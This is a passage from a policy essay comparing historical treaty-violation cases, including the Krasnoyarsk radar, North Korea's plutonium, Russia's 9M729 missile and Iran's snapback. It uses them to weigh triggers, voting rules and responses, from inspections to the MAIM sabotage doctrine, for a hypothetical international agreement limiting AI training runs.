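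Under both options in Powell's paper, the United States would conclude no new treaty on strategic or space weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. This condition probably mattered more than the legal label. Krepon says Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty to reduce strategic forces. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American government that the radar would come down. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper.

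### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–94

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The declared amount was about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

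By July the agency's chemists had reason to doubt this. Reactor plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After t years the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is

2^(t/14.3) − 1

or about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated all the material in one operation, every sample should have given the same age. IPPNW (2023) reports that the samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

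The declared waste did not match the declared plutonium either. IAEA director general Hans Blix compared the two to gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Inspectors looked for the waste because it is harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre looked suspicious. One was a building that appeared to have a single storey when officials visited in September 1992, but satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, images showed that somebody had covered the ground with earth, erased the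 road and planted trees. On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, a measure it had never used against an undeclared site.

North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In its statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it said that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and that the United States had fabricated the intelligence about them. It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and start "the full exposure of all our military installations". It also objected to the large military exercise that American and South Korean forces had just resumed. The fear of exposure may have been genuine, as it was in Iraq.

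The IAEA's Board of Governors lacked proof, so it ruled on North Korea's refusal instead. On 1 April it found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, chiefly by denying access, and that the agency therefore could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It did not find that North Korea had made a bomb or even diverted plutonium. The finding came about nine months after the first inconsistencies and 51 days after the formal request.

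Estimates of the hidden plutonium varied. NRDC's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* lists 6 to 8 kg from the State Department, 8 to 9 kg from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and up to 24 kg from South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts. By the IAEA's guideline of 8 kg per bomb, the lowest estimate is too little for one bomb and the highest is enough for three. Governments also differed in how much they cared about each violation. Roberts (2001) observes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that Middle Eastern members of the treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. China, North Korea's ally, opposed sanctions and in May 1993 abstained even on resolution 825 (UN Security Council, 1993), which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

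In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty but continued to restrict inspections. A year later it destroyed some of the best remaining evidence. The fuel rods in its reactor would have shown whether they were the original set, as North Korea claimed, or whether it had secretly removed an earlier set and extracted the plutonium. To find out, inspectors would have had to select and secure certain rods as workers unloaded the reactor.

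The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) gives the sequence of events. On 12 May 1994 North Korea reported that it had already begun unloading the fuel rods. By the end of talks in Pyongyang on 27 May, the agency concluded that its chance to secure the rods would be gone within days. Some members of the Security Council wanted to warn of possible sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). On 30 May the Council's president issued a statement that "strongly urges" North Korea to preserve the evidence. Early in June Blix reported that the chance had been irreversibly lost. On 10 June the Board suspended the agency's non-medical aid to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

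Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium separation plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part. The Council had not imposed any new sanctions, so the threat of them presumably mattered more. Even with the freeze, the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration, according to a later report to its board. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

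### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014–19

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile, and the State Department repeated the charge every year through 2017.

According to Ryan's *After the INF Treaty* (2017), the American government told Moscow the Russian designation of the launch vehicle, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, because officials wanted to protect their sources. The treaty's commission met at American request in autumn 2016, for the first time in 13 years, but the meeting produced no result. By February 2017, according to a New York Times article that Ryan cites, Russia had two battalions equipped with the missile, each with four launchers.

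Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it showed reporters the missile's launch canister and gave the range as 480 km, just below the limit. It also accused the United States of violations involving target missiles, drones and a launcher in Romania. On ships, the same type of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Washington replied that the land version could not fire Tomahawks, partly because it lacked the software. Ryan thinks that Russia clearly broke the treaty if press reports were accurate, but that the United States may have come so close to breaking it that the difference is negligible. That comparison seems too generous to Russia, since he also describes the American capability as unintended and untested, whereas the Russian missile had apparently reached military units.

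European members of NATO had the most to fear from the missile, which could reach them but not the American mainland. The treaty's collapse would also have affected them most, because any new American missiles would probably have been based on their territory. NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation on 4 December 2018, more than four years after the first accusation and about six weeks after President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. The timing suggests the allies acted partly to avoid an open split with Washington, although American briefings may also have persuaded some of them.

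The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Russia kept its missile, and both countries were free to build more. Krepon speculates that Moscow took the risk because Russian generals had always resented giving up these missiles. In his account, they got them back while sharing the blame because Trump was so easily persuaded to withdraw.

### Weak evidence and differing interests

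The table divides each case at the date of the main finding. For the radar, this is the American finding of February 1985, because the only other party to the treaty was the accused.

| Case | First sign or accusation | Main finding | End point | Time to the finding | Time after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | October 1935 | League, October 1935 | Sanctions lifted, July 1936 | 8 days | 9 months |
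| Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | United States, February 1985 | Promise to dismantle, September 1989 | 19 months | 55 months |
| North Korea | July 1992 | IAEA board, April 1993 | Agreed Framework, October 1994 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 9M729 | July 2014 | NATO, December 2018 | American withdrawal, August 2019 | 52 months | 8 months |

In the first three cases, reaching the findings took about 28 months in total, and what followed took 83 months. In the missile case, the finding took longer than what followed. These figures are only a rough guide to the causes of delay, because governments can bargain before a finding and still lack evidence after one.

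In Ethiopia, weak evidence caused no delay. The League ruled within eight days but left oil out of its sanctions because its two leading members wanted to keep Italy as a partner. At Krasnoyarsk, the facts were in doubt for 19 months. For more than four years after that, Moscow tried to trade its compliance for concessions and Washington could not agree on a response. Most of this second delay came from a conflict between accuser and accused, which agreement among the accusers would not have resolved.

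Weak evidence mattered more in North Korea, where nobody could measure the missing plutonium. But North Korea kept the evidence weak by refusing inspectors access, and the Board's finding on that refusal made it possible to respond without a measurement. The Security Council still did little, mainly because its members disagreed about sanctions, which China would probably have resisted even if inspectors had found several kilograms of plutonium.

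The 9M729 is the best example of weak evidence delaying a response. American officials were convinced of the violation by 2014, but the allies had to rely on intelligence that Washington shared only in part. They had some reason for caution. Roberts mentions earlier American charges that had failed to convince friendly governments, including the claim that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He also notes that disputing American evidence must be more convenient for other governments than joining in punishing a violator. Weak evidence may therefore have caused less of the delay than the allies' professed doubts suggest.

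Overall, differing interests were the greater obstacle. Conclusive evidence did not save Ethiopia, and NATO's agreement about the missile did not change Russia's behavior. The accused state changed course only in the Krasnoyarsk case and, in part, in the North Korean case. In both, it wanted something the accuser could give or withhold.

Four chosen cases cannot establish a general rule. All four became famous because they went badly, whereas disputes that end quickly and quietly, like the one over Soviet silos in 1973, attract less attention. Another selection might support different conclusions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, for instance, examines Krasnoyarsk and North Korea, but also Iraq and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. The accusation was probably correct in all four cases here, so they don't show the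 harm of acting on a false one, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

The comparison also leaves out violations that nobody ever found, so it understates how much a lack of evidence hinders a response. The Soviet Union ran a huge illegal biological weapons programme for well over a decade before a defector revealed its scale in 1989. Until then, other governments' interests hardly mattered, because they did not know what there was to respond to.

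### From missiles and plutonium to training runs

Several features of these cases would probably recur with a hidden training run. Members could rule on a refusal of access when they cannot prove what the chips computed, as the IAEA's Board did. Secret intelligence would be slow to convince allies, and an embargo on chips could fail if one supplier stayed out, much as German coal would have kept Italian industry running. But training would move much faster than the past violations did. In the 19 months that Washington took to reach a firm finding on the radar, the invented state could complete about four runs of 10^26 FLOP, and even the 46 days before the League's sanctions took effect would be enough for 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training also leaves neither a lasting object like the radar, which stood in plain view for six years, nor physical waste that chemists could date years later. The chips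 and cooling towers at the mill are durable, but they would not show what the chips had computed, and tearing them down would not remove the finished model. The unloading of North Korea's reactor is a closer parallel because it destroyed evidence, but that took weeks, while the operators of a data centre could erase their logs in minutes.

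## Setting triggers and choosing a response

In 1988 the Reagan administration was sure that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke a treaty, but its agencies had no specific response to propose. The American strategist Iklé (1960) had described this difficulty almost thirty years earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. He argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

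### After detection

Iklé examined four consequences of a detected violation in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961): the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. According to Roberts, who reassessed the article forty years later, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might avoid a confrontation to protect other policies it cared about more.

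Restoration has a weakness that simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G if nobody notices, and the other side detects it with probability d. If the injured states only restore the balance, a detected cheat ends up where it started. Its expected gain is (1 − d) × G, which is never below zero, so it might as well try. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the others also impose a penalty P, cheating stops paying when

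P > G × (1 − d) / d

To deter a violation, the penalty has to exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and four times the gain if the chance is 20 percent. Deterring a hidden training run takes a larger penalty, because nobody can fully restore the earlier situation once the model exists. If the state keeps half the gain even after detection, the penalty at a 50 percent chance of detection has to exceed one and a half times the gain.

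Such penalties also burden those who impose them. Iklé wrote that states that want to deter violations must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms competition. Trachtenberg (2026) likewise argues in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* that exposing an adversary's preparations does not guarantee deterrence.

Roberts found governments much better equipped in 2001 than in 1961. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own inspectors or commissions, and the Security Council had become a court of last resort. Governments had also learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. Yet he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the violator's regime had changed. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though the context had changed fundamentally.

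Roberts thought joint action had become easier because the worst violators were isolated states, such as Iraq and North Korea, and the major powers broadly agreed on the value of the treaties. This part of his optimism does not carry over to AI, because the likeliest suspects in an agreement on training include its two strongest members, as in the Cold War world that Iklé described.

### Staying below the threshold

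A state that expects a penalty for a large violation can commit small ones instead. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described such salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his example, a child told to stay out of the water dips his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No step is much worse than the last, so the parent never finds a good moment to object, and eventually the child is swimming.

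The other common method is the fait accompli, in which a state finishes the forbidden act before anyone can respond. After Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936, France and Britain had to either accept the result, which was easier, or start a fight to reverse it.

The hypothetical state can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day and a half, before other governments can meet to discuss it. It can carry out larger projects in stages.

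### A series of small runs

Suppose the members of an agreement must declare every run above 10^24 FLOP, and have promised to impose sanctions for any undeclared run above 10^25. The invented state secretly carries out twelve runs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, each continuing the training of the same model. Each run takes about 12 days on 20,000 chips. After 139 days, the model's training has used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times the trigger for sanctions, though no single run reached it.

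Members might never respond even if they noticed every run. Suppose each run does them 1 unit of harm, and imposing sanctions would do them 5 units of harm but end the series of runs.

| Runs finished | Harm already done | Harm from the next run | Harm that sanctions can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

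Sanctions are never worthwhile if members weigh their cost against the harm from the next run alone, but they are worthwhile until the end of the sixth run if members consider the whole series. From the eighth run on, it is too late, because most of the harm is done and sanctions cannot undo it. But after two runs, members do not know that ten more will follow.

Under a cumulative trigger, the members agree in advance to add up all the undeclared computing a state has done in the past twelve months and to respond when the total passes 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical state would pass that threshold three days into its second run. Counting by model, as New York's law does, would also cover the series of runs, but the accusers would have to show that each run continued from the last, which counting by state does not require.

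The state could still use its full allowance of 10^25 FLOP every year, but without the cumulative count it could do 25 times as much, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, in small slices.

The count also works even if monitoring misses some runs. If members have a 50 percent chance of noticing each run, they have a 99.7 percent chance of noticing at least two of the twelve, which is enough. On average, they make their second discovery at the fourth run.

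In uncertain cases, members could weight each suspected run by its probability, so that a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP that they consider 34 percent likely adds 2.7 × 10^24 to the total. Four such suspicions would set off the trigger. But a large country with hundreds of data centres will attract more false suspicions than a small one, even if it is honest. A weighted count therefore seems a fair reason to demand inspections but a poor reason to impose sanctions.

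### Precise and vague triggers

NATO has faced a similar question about cyber attacks. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, but the treaty does not define how much damage a cyber attack must do to qualify. At their 2014 Wales summit, the allies announced that they would decide this case by case. In Brussels in 2021, they added that a series of significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack, but they set no numerical threshold.

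When allies keep the trigger for a response vague, an attacker cannot be sure how much damage is safe to inflict. Vagueness also lets the allies avoid a response they do not want. In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for a cyber attack that disabled government services. Its government considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. NATO had never invoked the article over a cyber attack by then, and an attacker could reasonably have concluded that it would tolerate damage on that scale.

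Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend ambiguity with two examples. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without a numerical definition. The first example is weakened by the possibility that rivals have other reasons for leaving the American power grid alone. It also concerns catastrophic attacks, and an attacker who escalates in small steps need not approach that threshold.

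The law can state a trigger for training in FLOP, but a numerical trigger works well only if members can measure what happened. Suppose analysts estimate from the cooling equipment that the mill holds between 13,000 and 33,000 chips. A sixty-day run would then come to between 2.7 × 10^25 and 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above a trigger of 10^25, but a trigger of 5 × 10^25 falls inside it, and members could argue until the run was over about whether it had been crossed. Negotiators can reduce such arguments by basing the trigger on something easier to establish, such as undeclared chips or a refused inspection.

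They can also combine the two approaches by setting a precise trigger for mild responses and giving a vague warning about severe ones. The hypothetical state would then know that any undeclared cluster would bring inspectors, but it could not calculate how much training it could do before facing a severe response.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic response takes effect once a violation is found, without another decision. It is more credible than a discretionary one, because the violator has nobody to lobby, and it spares each government the blame for choosing a confrontation. But it takes effect even if the finding is mistaken, and it leaves no room for a quiet settlement.

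In practice, discretion tends to return at an earlier stage, when someone decides whether the trigger has been met. In 1985 the US Congress made most aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Aid would stop automatically without the certificate, but the president decided whether to sign it. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed every year until 1990, despite mounting evidence of a weapons programme, while Pakistan was helping the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union. Bush declined to sign only after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

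If an AI agreement automatically suspended chip deliveries after a finding, the officials responsible for the finding would face the same pressure. To avoid the suspension, they might demand stronger evidence than the agreement requires. Automatic consequences are therefore safer when they are mild, because nobody has much reason to suppress the finding.

### Who votes, and on what

The voting rule determines which mistakes a group is likely to make. Suppose 15 governments vote on a response, and each independently judges the case correctly 90 percent of the time.

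| Rule | Chance of a response if the state is guilty | If it is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 must agree to respond | 21% | Almost zero |
| Ten must agree | 99.8% | Almost zero |
| Eight must agree | Over 99.9% | 0.003% |
| One can start a response, and all 15 must agree to stop it | Almost 100% | 79% |

Unanimity protects innocent states but lets four out of five guilty ones escape. The last rule, sometimes called reverse consensus, catches more of the guilty but fails to protect the innocent. A majority does best, but only because the example assumes that governments judge independently and vote honestly. If six of the 15 are allies of the accused and always vote no, only nine votes are left, so a threshold of eight can still be met but a threshold of ten cannot. Great powers usually demand a veto for that reason.

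The nuclear agreement with Iran offered a way around the veto. Security Council resolution 2231 of July 2015 ended the UN sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned, a mechanism diplomats called the snapback. Russia and China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but here a veto could only block the resolution keeping the old ones lifted.

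The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members said it had lost the right to do so, and the UN did not restore its sanctions. Iran had begun to exceed the agreed limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreement permitted 3.67 percent. Britain, France and Germany could still invoke the snapback but held back for years because they hoped to revive the agreement.

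Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. The two sides did not reach a deal. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

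The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not prevent the legal result. But they could refuse to carry it out, and both joined Iran in calling the snapback invalid. This weakens the sanctions, which depend on customs officers and banks in every state. The sanctions also did not restore compliance. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, Iran declared that its September inspection agreement with the agency was over.

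Governments were still reluctant to act after the veto was removed. Six years passed between Iran's first breach of the limits and the European notification. One reason was presumably that the snapback restored all the old sanctions at once and could be used only once, so the three governments would have lost their main leverage by using it. An AI agreement could give members a series of smaller snapbacks, each restoring one restriction. It would also have to specify who may invoke them after a member has left, and shorten the 30-day period, because the invented state can complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

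### Matching the response to the evidence

Members usually have options between ignoring a suspicion and punishing the state. They can rank the possible responses by how much harm each would do if the state were innocent, and require more confidence for the more harmful ones. The third column shows the threshold for acting, C / (C + L), using L = 4 and an invented value of C for each response.

| Response | Cost if the state is innocent (C) | Belief required | Can members undo it? | Effect on a run under way |
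|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | 0.2 | 5% | Yes, except for exposed secrets | None, unless inspectors may seal the power supply |
| Suspending chip deliveries | 2 | 33% | Yes, with some delay | Slow, as the chips are already installed |
| Matching preparations | 4 | 50% | Yes, until training begins | None |
| Broad sanctions | 12 | 75% | Partly | Depends on the state's leaders |
| Disruption | 76 | 95% | No | Could stop or delay it |

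All three assessors of the mill would support more inspection. The middle one, whose estimate is 34 percent, is just suspicious enough to support suspending chip deliveries too. The most suspicious, whose estimate is 71 percent, would also prepare to match the run. None of them would support broad sanctions or disruption before an inspection had raised their estimates.

The table is calculated as if every response would prevent all the harm, which favors the milder ones. If a suspension of deliveries prevented only a tenth of it, the required belief would rise from 33 to 83 percent. The responses that are easiest to reverse mostly leave the run going. Members can make a suspension more effective by aiming it at what the suspected site needs soonest, such as replacement parts. They can also let each measure lapse after 30 days unless new evidence supports it, so that an innocent state doesn't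 have to campaign for its removal.

Other members could make matching preparations, the counterpart of Iklé's restoration, by assembling declared clusters ready to train a comparable model if the accused state refuses to stop. The threat is reversible as long as the chips remain idle.

Roberts would add defensive measures, because a violator is more likely to use a forbidden weapon if nobody has prepared for it. Against a hidden model, this might mean protecting computer networks and stockpiling medicines. Members can begin such preparations before a violation is found, because they threaten nobody and remain useful if the suspicion is false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy centred on resilience, intended to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability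 on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Others think that any restraint must be backed by a threat of disruption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

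They think this situation largely exists already, because large data centres are hard to protect and states need no treaty to threaten them. They describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert interference, open cyber operations and physical attacks on facilities to wider hostilities. To avoid accidental escalation, states would explain the steps to one another beforehand and build large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Inspections would help states avoid attacking a data centre that only serves consumers.

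Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that victims may not know who sabotaged them. They argue that the prospect of losing its project can deter a state, whoever is responsible.

The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. This trigger is a poor fit for the mill. Much of a recursion would be inference, with finished models working as researchers, so it could begin without a training run above any cap. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the largest published estimate for a training run, could also break an agreement without being a bid for dominance.

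### Would the threat deter?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not change a rival's choice. They point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Iklé's argument about restoration applies here too. If the worst a state risks by continuing is the outcome it would get by complying, it may as well try.

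A state whose project is sabotaged ends up somewhat worse off than one that complies, because it also loses its investment. The hypothetical state's chips are worth about $625 million. If the prize is as large as MAIM's supporters believe, that loss is small by comparison, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect a state facing such pressure to choose less risky methods. This is a reasonable case that the threat would delay a rival, which is a weaker claim than saying it would deter one. They also argue that no state that anticipated such a response would in practice pursue dominance at all costs,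 but this assumes much of what the critics dispute.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise that a lead would be decisive, partly because China and the United States seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Neither side can point to an example, so a government's view of MAIM will depend heavily on a forecast.

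### Observability

States can be nearly certain of sabotaging a rival's AI project only if they are nearly certain to detect it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can watch each other well enough. First, chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. Third, those services have to watch many laboratories at many sites at once. Fourth, the spying that MAIM depends on looks to its target like the theft of secrets and may itself provoke a crisis.

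Errors in either direction would be dangerous. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a new method altogether. Arnold also describes how each side has a reason to attack first if it believes the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough.

David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. The fast procedure of questions, inspection and vote took 19 days in the invented case, so if Abecassis is right, members would have to act on evidence that nobody had checked. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections could support earlier triggers with wider safety margins, which brings their proposal closer to an ordinary verified agreement.

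### Escalation

A state whose data centre has been attacked may retaliate against other targets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence based on the threat of such attacks would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier, and that eventual escalation seems plausible unless the rivals reduce their threats. But it also argues that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

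Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same comparison when they argue that the dangers critics attribute to MAIM, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That is a fair answer when the alternative is an unregulated race. Members of an agreement have other alternatives, including inspections and sanctions, and should compare disruption with those.

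Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 damaged Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The strikes may well have delayed the programme, but they left outsiders knowing less about it. An attack on the mill could likewise destroy chips while a copy of the model survived elsewhere, and the state would be very unlikely to admit inspectors afterwards.

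### Legality

The United Nations Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not obviously an attack. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that it feared Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

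Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, which may happen but is a prediction about future law. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises questions that would remain even in an armed conflict, such as whether AI companies and scientists are lawful targets when their systems support military operations. It also notes that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be.

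Milder measures have a firmer legal basis. Under the law of state responsibility, a state injured by another's breach may suspend some of its own obligations toward the violator. Such countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. Because they require a breach, members could use them against a member that cheated, but not against a state that trained a large model without ever having joined the agreement.

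### What the MIRI draft permits against outsiders

The MIRI draft nevertheless applies its most severe provisions to members and non-members alike. Scher and colleagues would let a member take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence and says the speed of the threat may require acting before an attack. It cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

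A state may use this power only when action is necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, action should come only after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians and may not seek territory or regime change. As soon as security allows, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

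A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are strict because North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they may also discourage states from joining. A treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it, so the members' promise not to retaliate would give no protection against retaliation by a non-member.

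The draft's voting rules also make it procedurally easier to attack the mill than to inspect it. A challenge inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, and the state concerned then has 24 hours to grant access. A Protective Action requires only that one member consider the evidence credible, and the council reviews it afterwards, again by consensus. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, and they point out that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself. Negotiators could still let any member demand an inspection, and allow force only after an inspection had been refused or had failed and a vote had been held without the accuser and the accused.
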